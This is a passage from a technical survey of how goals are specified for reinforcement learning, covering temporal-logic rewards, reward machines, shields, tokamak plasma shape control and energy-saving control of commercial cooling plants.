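- "Always" takes the lowest score in its interval, and "eventually" the highest.

Suppose a gripper must stay within 2 cm of its target for one second. With d as the distance in centimetres, the formula is G[0,1](2 − d ≥ 0). Five measurements over the second give distances of 0.5, 1.2, 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4 cm. The margins, 2 − d, are 1.5, 0.8, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.6 cm, and the robustness score is the lowest margin, 0.3. Every measurement could be wrong by up to 0.3 cm and the gripper would still have met the requirement. If the middle distance had been 2.4 cm, the score would have been −0.4.

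As a reward, this score distinguishes a near miss from a bad one, but it depends only on the worst moment. A gripper that hovers 1.7 cm away for the whole second gets the same 0.3 as one that drifts that far only once. Meng and colleagues also point out that satisfaction depends on the whole trajectory, so the learner still needs a memory and often gets little useful feedback along the way.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) combines the two methods by using STL formulas as the events that move a reward machine from state to state. In the first test, a simulated agent had to pick up a key and then open a door. On a 12-by-12 grid, the agent with the machine earned an average reward of 0.98 over five training runs, compared with 0.20 for the same algorithm (PPO) without it. An average of 0.20 would be consistent with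 one success and four complete failures. On a 7-by-7 grid, the two agents did equally well. The formulas in this test only check whether the agent has the key and has opened the door, so the benefit probably comes from the machine's memory and staged rewards rather than from robustness scores.

Their cart-pole experiment makes more use of STL. A cart balancing a pole had to move to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there. The machine paid 1 point per step at first, 2 after the cart had reached A, and 10 for each step in B. Some policies stopped at A and kept collecting 2 points. The team therefore added a formula for being stuck:

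F[100,200] G[0,300] (x < 0).

The formula is true if, starting at some step between 100 and 200, the cart stays on the left side for 300 steps. A separate machine ended the episode when the formula became true. All ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000 with this machine, whereas some levelled off at about 800 without it. The formula is method guidance, since the engineers did not object to a cart on the left in itself but had seen learning get stuck there.

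Tasks with deadlines that start partway through require another kind of memory. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, required simulated robots to visit two regions in order, avoid two others, and return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. Their reward machine starts a clock whenever a deadline begins and gives the clock readings to the policy. In five simulated environments, policies trained this way satisfied the task at optimal or nearly optimal rates. Policies that instead used up to 500 past observations or a recurrent network did much worse once the task included the deadline. However, the machine may need a separate memory entry for each pending deadline, and the experiments capped the number of entries at 50.

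### New formulas for a trained robot

A reward machine describes one task, so a robot trained with it has to train again for a different task. Several groups have tried to train a single policy that accepts any formula over a fixed set of propositions. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compared five such methods in 19 variants of three environments. The first is a grid of letters. In the second, a simple point robot, a wheeled robot or a four-legged robot has to cross coloured zones. In the third, a simulated robot arm reaches for or avoids coloured regions.

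A typical training formula asks the robot to avoid *a* and *b* until it reaches *c*, then to avoid *d* and *e* until it reaches *f*. The coffee task has the same form. Each method trained for 15 million steps. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the formula, first for formulas like those in training and then for unseen ones:

| Method | What the policy receives | Letters | Zones | Arm |
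|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The part of the formula still to be satisfied | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals chosen by a search | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | A numerical summary of the automaton | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | A numerical summary of the subgoal sequence | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
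| GenZ-LTL | Only the current subgoal | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

GenZ-LTL probably generalises best because its policy handles a longer formula as more of the same short problems. The benchmark's team also developed GenZ-LTL, so a comparison by another group would be valuable. The unseen formulas are also a modest test, because they are mostly longer chains of familiar pieces, and every letter or colour in them appeared in training. Handling a new proposition, such as a printer for the office robot, remains a problem for future work.

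Tasks that never end were harder. When the robot had to keep returning to two zones and never enter two others, GCRL-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 46% of runs and DeepLTL in 34%. GenZ-LTL, the only one of the three that models safety constraints explicitly, did so in 4%. Success also fell with more complex robots, camera images instead of distance sensors, and moving zones. All the methods took longer routes than necessary.

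Guo and İşik's team also tested policies trained for single robots on groups of robots. When all the robots had to be in the same zone at the same time, the best method succeeded in 69% of runs. The robots had no way to communicate, so one could not wait for another to finish part of its job.

### Specifications too coarse to learn from

A correct formula can still give a learner too little guidance. For example, a reward machine that rewards only the delivery gives the robot nothing until it has found both the coffee and the office. In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) use the automaton to guide the learner more closely. For each state of the automaton, their program extracts the subgoals that move the task forward and the conditions that must hold to avoid failure. After a failed attempt, the learner treats a place it did reach as if that had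 been the subgoal, so it can still learn from the attempt. They ran a resulting policy on a real robot arm in a cabinet-like space.

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, change the specification itself. Their system, AutoSpec, works with a small language in which the coffee task reads "(achieve coffee; achieve office) ensuring no plant". It translates this into a graph whose vertices are regions and whose edges are short tasks: get from this region to the next without leaving the safe area. If the policy for an edge succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec tries four repairs, using data from the policy's own runs:

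- It shrinks the target to the part that runs have actually reached, or removes places where runs failed from the safe area. In a nine-room test where the goal included a blocked room, the first change raised success from 15% to 85%. In another, the second raised it from 30% to 75% by steering the robot away from a narrow passage.
- It adds a waypoint halfway along successful runs, which raised success on a long route from 20% to 90%.
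- It separates starting points that led to success from those that led to failure and keeps only the good ones. Success rose from 40% to 80%.
- It adds a detour through another region in the graph, which made a task possible when the direct path was blocked.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying the refined specification also satisfies the original. For instance, reaching the accessible half of the coffee corner still counts as reaching the coffee corner. AutoSpec can therefore add guidance on how to do the task without loosening the goal, which an engineer's hand-written bonus can't guarantee. But the refined specification can also exclude good runs. The robot that avoided the narrow passage took a longer route. And if the expert forgot to mention the plants, the proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid them, because a run that tramples them can still satisfy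 the original specification.

AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn its repairs from. In a 100-room test with several stages and alternative routes, it raised the success rate from near zero to about 60% when paired with DiRL, an algorithm that explores the edges systematically. With LSTS, which spread its attempts over all edges, some stages never succeeded, so AutoSpec had no successful runs of those stages to learn from.

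### Why most open-ended goals cannot be learned reliably

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved a limit that applies to every algorithm. It concerns the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which requires the learner to return, with high probability, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. The number of samples needed may depend on the size of the environment and the required precision, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities.

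They showed that such an algorithm exists for a formula if and only if the formula is *finitary*, which means that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. Neither half of the coffee formula is finitary, because after any number of steps the robot may still deliver the coffee and may still step on a plant.

The proof uses pairs of environments that the learner cannot tell apart. For example, a robot is in a lobby with two jammed doors, and its goal is to reach the office eventually. Each push opens a door with probability p. One door leads to the office and the other to a storeroom with no way out. In a second building, the doors are swapped.

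If the learner is allowed a million pushes and p is one in a billion, there is a 99.9% chance that no door opens during training and the learner has to guess. In at least one of the two buildings, it will guess wrong about half the time or more. A wrong guess is the worst possible mistake, because a robot that keeps pushing the right door reaches the office with probability 1, while one that keeps pushing the wrong door never gets there. Allowing more pushes doesn't help, because p can be made smaller still, and neither does a simulator that lets the learner try any action in any state.

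A deadline removes the difficulty by changing the goal. If the robot must arrive within 60 steps, it succeeds less than once in ten million attempts even when it picks the right door, so picking the wrong one barely lowers its chance of success. Discounting has the same effect. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 100 for arriving, picking the right door gives an expected return of about 0.00001. The learner can then meet the guarantee, but only because the new goal hardly distinguishes a robot that eventually delivers every coffee from one that never delivers any.

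*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) generalises this reply. An objective is learnable if a program can compute, for any desired precision, how many steps of a run are enough to determine the objective's value to that precision. A discounted return meets this condition. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the rewards after step 1,000 add at most 0.0043 to the return.

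The same paper describes many existing methods as pursuing "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives. These methods replace the formula with a reward that has an adjustable parameter, and the best policy for the reward becomes the best for the formula only as the parameter approaches a limit that no training run reaches. One example is the scheme that Bozkurt and colleagues adopt for their machine. For a goal such as "visit the coffee machine again and again", it gives a reward of r at each visit, then discounts by 1 − r after a visit and by 1 − r² after any other step. A robot at the machine on every step gets a total discounted reward of exactly 1. A robot that starts there and returns every tenth step satisfies the formula equally well, but gets only 0.56 with r = 0.1. With r = 0.01 it gets 0.92, and the total approaches 1 as r approaches zero. In their experiments, the team used a discount of 0.99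 everywhere for simplicity, so the results don't test this scheme.

The theorem is a worst-case result, so it rules out a guarantee that covers every possible building but leaves open how well a method works in a particular one. For example, an engineer who knows that any door that can open has at least a 1% chance of opening on each push could identify the right door with near certainty after pushing each one a thousand times.

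### Shields that keep the goal within reach

A trained policy can still violate its formula. A *shield* prevents this by checking each action before the robot carries it out and replacing any action that would cause a violation. A shield resembles an action mask, but a program derives it from the formula, and it accounts for later steps. The coffee robot's shield would block a step onto a plant and also any step after which the robot could no longer avoid one.

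The shield must rely on assumptions about the environment to look ahead, and these can be wrong. Suppose the shield was designed on the assumption that the corridor to the office is always clear, and somebody puts a large plant in the middle of it. The shield keeps the robot from hitting the plant, so the robot waits there and never delivers the coffee, even though it has broken no safety rule.

In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a shield that repairs its assumptions while the system runs. They write the specification in GR(1), a part of LTL that separates what the environment will do (assumptions) from what the system must do (guarantees). A synthesis program computes the *winning region*, the set of situations from which some strategy can meet every guarantee as long as the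 assumptions hold. The shield permits only actions that keep the system in this region.

One of their tests is a mine with a pump. The pump must run after the water gets high and must be off after methane appears, because it could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two guarantees contradict each other and no permitted action remains. The repair then takes these steps:

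1. A monitor detects that the assumption has failed and pauses the system.
2. A logic-learning program weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
3. The synthesis program checks whether some strategy can still meet all the guarantees.
4. If none can, the learning program weakens the guarantees as well, and the synthesis program builds a new shield. In the mine, the pump now has to run after high water only if there is no methane.

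The team also wanted high water always to be cleared eventually. The synthesis program showed that this was impossible, because methane might never go away. The team therefore added the assumption that methane-free periods of two steps keep recurring, a condition that an engineer could easily have overlooked without the check.

In deployment, where high water and methane could coincide, a policy with a fixed shield for both guarantees never met the repaired specification, though it had always complied in training. With the adaptive shield, the policy always met the specification and earned a similar reward (−765, against −747 with the fixed shield). A fixed controller built from the repaired specification also met it every time, but its reward was only −1,018 because it could not learn when pumping would reduce the reward least.

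In the video game *Seaquest*, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The experiment made oxygen fall twice as fast below a certain level, which the original specification did not allow for. Policies with fixed shields built on the old assumption almost always failed. The adaptive shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen in every run by giving up only the dives that had become impossible, and its policy averaged 59 points. Policies trained with two constrained learning methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, also never ran out of oxygen, but they were so cautious that they scored about 20.

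Perfect compliance in these tests means satisfying the repaired guarantees, which can be weaker than the ones the expert wrote. The changes are readable, but the system makes them without the expert's approval. Georgescu and colleagues also state that their shield keeps the liveness goals achievable but does not enforce them. A coffee robot with such a shield could always reach the office, but its policy would determine whether it went there.

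## Plasma shaping in a fusion device

The goals in a fusion experiment are mostly target values to maintain. A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. The controller sets the voltages on coils around the vessel to keep the plasma's electric current, its position and the shape of its cross-section close to their targets. A tall, or *elongated*, cross-section holds heat better than a round one, but it is unstable because any small vertical drift grows exponentially unless the coils correct it. If they fail to, the plasma can hit the wall and collapse. This collapse, called a *disruption*, can put damaging forces on the machine.

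Engineers usually build the controller from many parts. The conference talk *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023) lists four steps: choose which combination of coils will control each quantity, calculate coil currents and voltages in advance, design feedback controllers to correct deviations, and tune each controller. Most of the feedback controllers are PID controllers, which respond to the present error, its sum over time and its rate of change. No sensor measures the plasma's outline directly, so another program has to estimate it from magnetic readings in real time. Engineers must also keep the feedback loops from disturbing one another, and they have to redo much of this work for each new plasma shape.

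### One network for nineteen coils

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these parts with a single policy on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy is a small neural network that receives 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and the targets for that moment, and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

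The team trained the policy entirely in simulation, usually for one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. In the experiments, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. The policy's weights did not change after training.

The simulator calculates the plasma's outline exactly, so the reward can depend on the outline even though the real machine has no sensor for it. The policy must learn to produce the right outline from the magnetic readings alone.

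### From physical errors to one reward

The designer begins with a list of physical targets. These can include the plasma current, 32 points on the desired outline, the elongation, and the location of any *X-point*. At an X-point, the magnetic field within the cross-section is zero and the outline crosses itself. A plasma with an active X-point is *diverted*, meaning its exhaust leaves along separate legs. A *limited* plasma touches the wall instead.

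The errors come in different units, so the program converts each one to a quality between 0 and 1. A common conversion, which Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, describe, has two settings called *good* and *bad*. With e as the error, it amounts to

q(e) = 2 / (1 + 19^((e − good)/(bad − good))), with a maximum of 1.

An error at or below *good* has a quality of 1, and one equal to *bad* has a quality of 0.1. For the plasma's shape, the default settings were 0.5 cm for *good* and 5 cm for *bad*. With these settings, an error of 1 cm has a quality of 0.84, and an error of 2 cm has 0.55. The quality never quite reaches zero, so even a poor policy gets some signal about which way to improve.

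The program then has to combine the qualities into one reward. Suppose the plasma current has a quality of 0.9 and the shape 0.3. A plain average gives 0.6, and the same small improvement in either quality raises it by the same amount. The equally weighted geometric mean is G = √(0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.52. Its slope with respect to a quality q is G/(2q), which is 0.29 for the current and 0.87 for the shape. The slope is three times as large for the shape because its quality is a third of the current's.

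The other combination that Degrave and Felici's team used is a weighted *smooth maximum*:

S = Σ wᵢqᵢe^(αqᵢ) / Σ wᵢe^(αqᵢ).

The weights wᵢ express the importance of each goal. With α = 0 the formula is a weighted average, and with a large positive α it approaches the highest quality, which explains its name. Designers of plasma controllers make α negative, so that it approaches the lowest quality instead. Several later controllers use α = −5:

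| Combination | Reward | Slope for the quality of 0.9 | Slope for the quality of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Smooth maximum, α = −5 | 0.33 | −0.09 | 1.09 |

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, explain the choice: a weighted sum lets a policy trade one goal for another, whereas this formula rewards only improvements to the worst goal. The formula can even slightly penalize improving the better quality. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 lowers the reward from 0.328 to 0.321, because the better quality then has less weight in the average. This effect disappears as the qualities move closer together.

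Roy and colleagues handled competing goals by adjusting multipliers during training. Here the formula shifts emphasis at every step to the goal furthest from its target. The designer still has to choose *good* and *bad* for each goal, and these settings determine how many centimetres of shape error count as much as a given error in the current.

### Operating limits, simulator gaps and stuck coils

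Much of the engineers' knowledge about TCV entered training by other routes, including rules for ending an episode. If the simulated plasma exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, the episode stopped and the policy received a large negative reward. Each step on TCV earns between 0 and 0.01 points, for a maximum of 100 per second, so ending an episode early can only lower a policy's total, unlike in the delivery robot example, where the robot does best by crashing early.

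The team also knew that its simulator was unreliable in some conditions. It used penalties and episode endings to keep the policy out of them, because good simulated results there might not have carried over to the real plasma. The team calls this technique *learned-region avoidance*.

The same technique solved a hardware problem. When the current in a coil changes direction and the requested voltage is too low, TCV's power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for some time. The engineers added a reward term that penalizes coil currents near zero. The trained policy raised the voltage when it reversed a current, so the current passed through zero quickly.

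The team built other knowledge into the simulator's settings. They measured the delays and noise of TCV's sensors and power supplies and reproduced them in the simulator. They also varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution between episodes, within ranges based on past experiments. The policy never received these values, so it had to learn to work across those ranges.

### Five plasmas and a pair of droplets

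For the first test, Degrave and Felici's team considered errors of up to 5 kA in the plasma current and 2 cm in the shape reasonable. The policy had to raise the current, elongate the plasma, move it by 10 cm, divert it and then return it to its starting condition. Policies for four more demanding shapes used the same training set-up with minor changes to the reward. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the real machine:

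| Experiment | Current error | Shape error |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sequence | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Elongation of 1.9 | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity (a D-shaped outline turned the other way) | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake" with two X-points | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

All five meet both thresholds. The smallest shape errors are hard to interpret precisely because the program that reconstructs the outline after an experiment is accurate only to about 1 cm. In the snowflake experiment, the policy reduced the distance between two X-points from 34 cm to 6.6 cm, with an error of 3.7 cm in their positions.

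The last experiment kept two separate plasmas, or droplets, in the vessel at once. The policy was rewarded for holding each droplet in place while increasing its current, but not for producing any particular shape. It held both droplets for the full 200 milliseconds of the test. The team thinks conventional methods could probably do this too, but only after a lot of work planning coil currents, estimating the state of two plasmas and tuning the controllers. With reinforcement learning, the engineers had to change the starting condition and write a new reward.

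### How little to specify

Degrave and Felici's team writes that a well-designed reward is "minimally specified", which gives the learning algorithm the most freedom in how it reaches the outcome. For example, the team trained a policy with a reward that covered only the plasma's position and current. The policy produced a plasma with low elongation, which removes the vertical instability, although nobody had specified low elongation. Some researchers in automated driving also prefer to specify what they want and not how to achieve it.

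The solution was good for the stated goals. An operator who also wanted the better heat confinement of a tall plasma would have had to include that in the goals. The example therefore supports leaving out guidance on method, but it doesn't show that a designer can safely leave out goals.

An experiment on EXL-50U, a compact tokamak in China, illustrates the risk. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reward that was the plain average of three quality scores, one each for the plasma's current, horizontal position and vertical position. In one discharge, the policy kept the horizontal position within 0.5 cm of its target on average, compared with 1.6 cm for the PID controller in a similar discharge. The average current error was about the same for both, but the largest was 32 kA with the policy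 and 19 kA with the PID controller.

The policy got these results by using the coils in an unusual way. It left two pairs that help shape the plasma almost unused, and it relied more on the coils that best control horizontal position and less on those that most affect vertical position. Guo and Chen's team presents this as a more efficient strategy but warns that it may reduce the margin of vertical stability in high-performance plasmas. The reward contained no term for that margin, and a separate PID controller handled fast vertical corrections, so training did little to make the policy preserve it.

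Guidance on method has its own drawback. Adishchev and Nurgaliev's team trained a policy to start up a simulated plasma in the Chinese tokamak EAST. The plasma starts small, against the inner wall, and must become diverted during startup. A policy that never attempts this step can still earn a decent reward, so the designers added 1 point per step for a diverted plasma once its current had passed 100 kA. All the other goals together could earn at most 1 point.

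The policy learned to make the transition, but it stretched the plasma much faster than the targets specified. The team suggests that this shape makes the transition smoother and more stable. The timing suggests a simpler explanation, that an early transition collects the bonus for longer. In all three runs described in detail, the X-points formed at a current of about 100 kA, just when the bonus becomes available, whatever the final target. Unlike a potential-based bonus, this one can change which policy is best.

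In 1,024 simulated tests, the policy formed a diverted plasma in 86% of cases and still had one at the end in 58%. For the highest range of target currents, these figures were 59% and 28%. Adishchev and colleagues attribute the failures in this range to targets that are probably infeasible without extra heating.

### Stricter rewards and steady errors

Tracey and Michi's team, which included several members of the original TCV group, tried to make the policies more accurate. Changing *good* and *bad* mattered a great deal in practice because training finds only an approximate solution, though in theory it should have little effect on the best policy.

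In a simple task, the policy had to hold a plasma in its starting shape. With the default settings, the average shape error in simulation was 0.57 cm, close to 0.5 cm, the error below which the quality stops improving. The team then set *good* to 0 and *bad* to 2.5 cm, so an error of 0.5 cm had a quality of 0.71. The average error fell to 0.20 cm.

The same change failed on the snowflake when the team applied it to the X-points from the start of training. The X-point error rose from 0.67 cm to 1.20 cm, and the shape error reached 4.5 cm. Under the strict settings, an X-point 5 cm from its target has a quality of about 0.006 and one 10 cm away has about 0.00002, so an agent early in training gets almost no signal when it improves. A strongly negative α makes this worse because the near-zero quality dominates the reward, so improvements elsewhere barely change it.

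Tracey and colleagues conclude that "reward function design is an art". Training with the default reward settings and then with the strict ones reduced the X-point error to 0.29 cm. The same amount of additional training with the default settings reduced it only to 0.54 cm, so the stricter reward accounts for much of the gain.

Knowledge about the order of a task's steps also helped. A policy for the basic sequence learned to handle limited plasmas, then stalled for days before it discovered how to divert one. The engineers let some of the simulators start partway through the sequence, which gave the policy many more attempts at the difficult step and cut training time from about 40 hours to 10.

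Another weakness was a small, persistent error. A PID controller adds up past errors, so its correction grows while a deviation persists. The TCV policy responded only to its present inputs, so it could not do this. Tracey and Michi's team added the average error in the plasma current so far as an input, which greatly reduced the steady error in simulation but slightly increased the shape error.

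*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) borrowed the same idea from classical control. The reward was the reduction in vertical displacement at each step. In one simulated test, adding the accumulated error cut a time-weighted measure of tracking error by 78%, to less than half of the PID controller's value. On the real machine, the learned controller took over in more than ten discharges. In seven representative ones, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, comparable to PID, with less control effort from the coils.

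### What depends on the simulator

In his talk, Tracey summed up the difference from conventional design with the phrase "Domain knowledge is in simulator". Engineers no longer have to design each feedback loop, but they must model the plasma, coils, sensors and power supplies well enough for a policy to transfer to the real device. He also noted that the TCV work needed simulator upgrades and several rounds of reward design before it succeeded.

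The experiments with stricter rewards show how the simulator can limit what a better specification achieves. The table compares average errors in simulation and in single discharges on TCV:

| Goal and policy | Simulation | TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, default reward with updated training | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Shape, stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |
| Snowflake X-points, earlier policy | 3.46 cm | 3.66 cm |
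| Snowflake X-points, stricter reward | 0.27 cm | 1.74 cm |

The stricter shape reward halved the error in simulation but gave a worse result on the machine. Tracey and Michi's team suspects that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the more precise policy was less able to handle it. The stricter X-point reward improved accuracy on the machine as well as in simulation, but the plasma in that run began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The average error reported for that run covers only the time before control failed.

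Results from DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, also point to the simulator. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) were the first to use reinforcement learning for magnetic control there. Their reward combined qualities for the shape, the plasma's centre and the X-point with α = −5. Training episodes ended if the plasma strayed more than 16 cm from its target.

The team trained its first policies in a simulator where the plasma started at a random temperature and then cooled. On the real machine, these policies made larger shape errors as the plasma pressure rose. For the second set, the team used measured temperature and density profiles, scaled by a different factor in each episode and then held constant. The new policies performed equally well at all the pressures tested, although they had fewer sensors. Their shape error stayed within 1.5 cm overall, and for one of the two policies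 it was below 1.2 cm in most cases. The X-point was typically off by 0.4 cm horizontally and 4 cm vertically. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to differences between the simulator and the experiments.

The group extended the method to changing shapes and missing sensors in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026). They trained one policy on 120 shapes from past experiments and switched off a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each episode. The policy followed changing targets on DIII-D without a separate controller for each pattern of sensor failures.

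However, the policy was less accurate than the conventional controller. In an independent simulator, its shape error was 3.4 to 4.5 cm on three tasks, compared with 1.9 to 2.7 cm for the conventional controller, which engineers had tuned for those conditions. In one real discharge, its X-point error was 6.9 cm, compared with 1.0 and 2.8 cm in the two simulators. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset. The conventional program for reconstructing the outline has a calibration that corrects for it, but the policy reads the sensors directly. If they are right, removing that program also removed some expert knowledge that nobody had put into the training.

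A simpler simulator runs faster but models less of the plasma's behavior. Guo and Chen's team trained its policy for EXL-50U in 30 to 40 minutes with a linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid body. The policy worked on limited plasmas but could not fully sustain diverted ones, because the model leaves out shape changes and X-point physics.

Engineers can test part of this dependence before an experiment by changing the simulator after training. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy to control the stored energy and magnetic field structure of a simulated plasma the size of ITER's. Its reward was the product of two qualities. Without retraining, the policy still controlled both quantities when the team replaced the heat transport model and changed several plasma conditions. But both the original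 and the replacement were simulations, so the test cannot reveal an error they share.

Degrave and Felici's team likewise does not guarantee that its policies will avoid disruptions, even though training penalised the conditions that lead to them. For a tokamak that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, the team recommends a separate protection system, such as a simpler controller that can take over.

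## Energy saving in commercial cooling plants

The plasma policies learned in a simulator, but Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had no accurate simulator of their cooling plants. Their program, BCOOLER, learned from the plants themselves while people were using the buildings. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems, and tested BCOOLER at a university and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Most of the operators' knowledge went into limits, which BCOOLER enforced by predicting the results of possible actions and discarding any that would break a limit.

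### The plant and its usual rules

A chiller plant makes cold water for air conditioning. The water flows through a loop of pipes to the buildings, where it absorbs heat from the air, and then returns to the plant. There a *chiller*, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a second loop that runs to cooling towers outside, where evaporation carries the heat away. In cold weather, some plants can switch off the chillers' compressors and cool the water passively.

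Operating a large cooling plant involves deciding how many chillers, towers and pumps to run and how hard to run them. Most of these decisions are made by choosing *setpoints*, which are target values such as a water temperature. PID controllers then adjust the machinery until the sensor readings match the setpoints (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*).

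Engineers normally program the decisions as a *sequence of operations*, a set of fixed rules for switching equipment and choosing setpoints. These rules are coarse. For example, running the cooling towers harder uses more fan power but sends colder water to the chillers, which then use less power. The best balance depends on the weather, the cooling load and which equipment is running, but the rules in Luo and Paduraru's comparison kept the water's temperature setpoint constant.

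### One decision every five minutes

Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 control values. These include the temperature setpoint of each chiller, how many chillers, towers and pumps to run, and the water flow and pressure.

Fifty-nine limits apply to the control values, and the program can check these before it acts. Another 24 limits apply to measurements, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant, so the program has to predict whether an action will break them. It uses ten neural networks that differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. Each network predicts the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 quantities will reach. Differences between the ten predictions indicate uncertainty. The program retrains the networks every day.

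A decision takes four steps:

1. The program generates up to about 100,000 combinations of control values that satisfy the 59 limits. Even a coarse grid would contain about 10 million combinations, so it applies the limits to one control value at a time and drops the forbidden branches early. Most candidates are small changes from the current settings.
2. The networks predict the results of each candidate.
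3. For an upper limit, the program adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their mean and discards the candidate if the total exceeds the limit.
4. It adds the standard deviation to the predicted power in the same way and picks the candidate with the lowest total.

Suppose the water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C). Candidate A has a predicted peak of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The program adds the two and discards A because the total, 45.2°F, exceeds the limit. B and C both pass. B is predicted to use 500 kW with a standard deviation of 10 kW, and C is predicted to use 495 kW with a standard deviation of 30 kW. The program adds the standard deviation again and chooses B, because its total is 510 kW and C's is 525 kW. In 5% of decisions, the program explores by subtracting the standard deviation instead and choosing at random, with better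 scores more likely to be picked. C is then more likely to be chosen than B, because it scores 465 kW against B's 490 kW, and trying it produces data about an uncertain option.

The Turtlebot's rules worked through penalties during training, whereas these limits apply each time the controller chooses an action. The networks predict the temperature rather than whether it will break a limit, so operators can change the limit without retraining them. If a prediction is wrong, the filter can allow an action that breaks the limit or reject one that doesn't.

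### What the experts supplied

The main document for each site is a *facility configuration*, which lists the sensors the program may read, the control values it may change and in what steps, the quantity to minimise, and the limits, written as inequalities. A simple limit is that a chiller's setpoint must be at or below 42°F. Each limit on a measurement must concern a single sensor that the actions can affect, but the bound can be complicated. One temperature bound used nested maximum and minimum functions of six other values, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager.

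Experts also helped to correct the predictions. The old rules nearly always led to the same actions, so the historical data contained little evidence about the alternatives. Networks trained on this data predicted energy use well from the weather and load, but their predictions barely changed when the control values changed, so they were useless for choosing between actions. The team wrote down a few dozen relationships that experts expected and that held in the data. For instance, at a load of about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less.

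The team tested the networks against these relationships, and the average test result became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new version. To improve this average, the team cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, even where this made ordinary prediction errors larger. It also trained the networks only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much. Such checks seem unusual. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect the accuracy of a prediction to the energy it saves.

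A chiller should not switch on and off more than once in two hours, but the networks cover only the next 15 minutes. The team therefore wrote rules by hand for the number of chillers running and used the learned part to set the other values. These rules are method guidance, and training cannot correct them if they are wrong.

### Why limits and not penalties

The 15-minute horizon was chosen partly because facility managers found a fixed period easier to understand than discounting. A manager can judge whether the water should stay below 45°F for the next 15 minutes, but a discount factor of 0.99 is harder to interpret. The drawback is that such a short horizon probably leaves out later savings, such as those from cooling a building before a hot afternoon.

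Small violations of the measurement limits were acceptable, which made penalties a natural choice, but the team rejected them because specific penalty values proved "very hard to elicit". A facility manager can say whether a situation is acceptable, but to set a penalty they would have to decide how many kilowatt-hours each degree of violation is worth.

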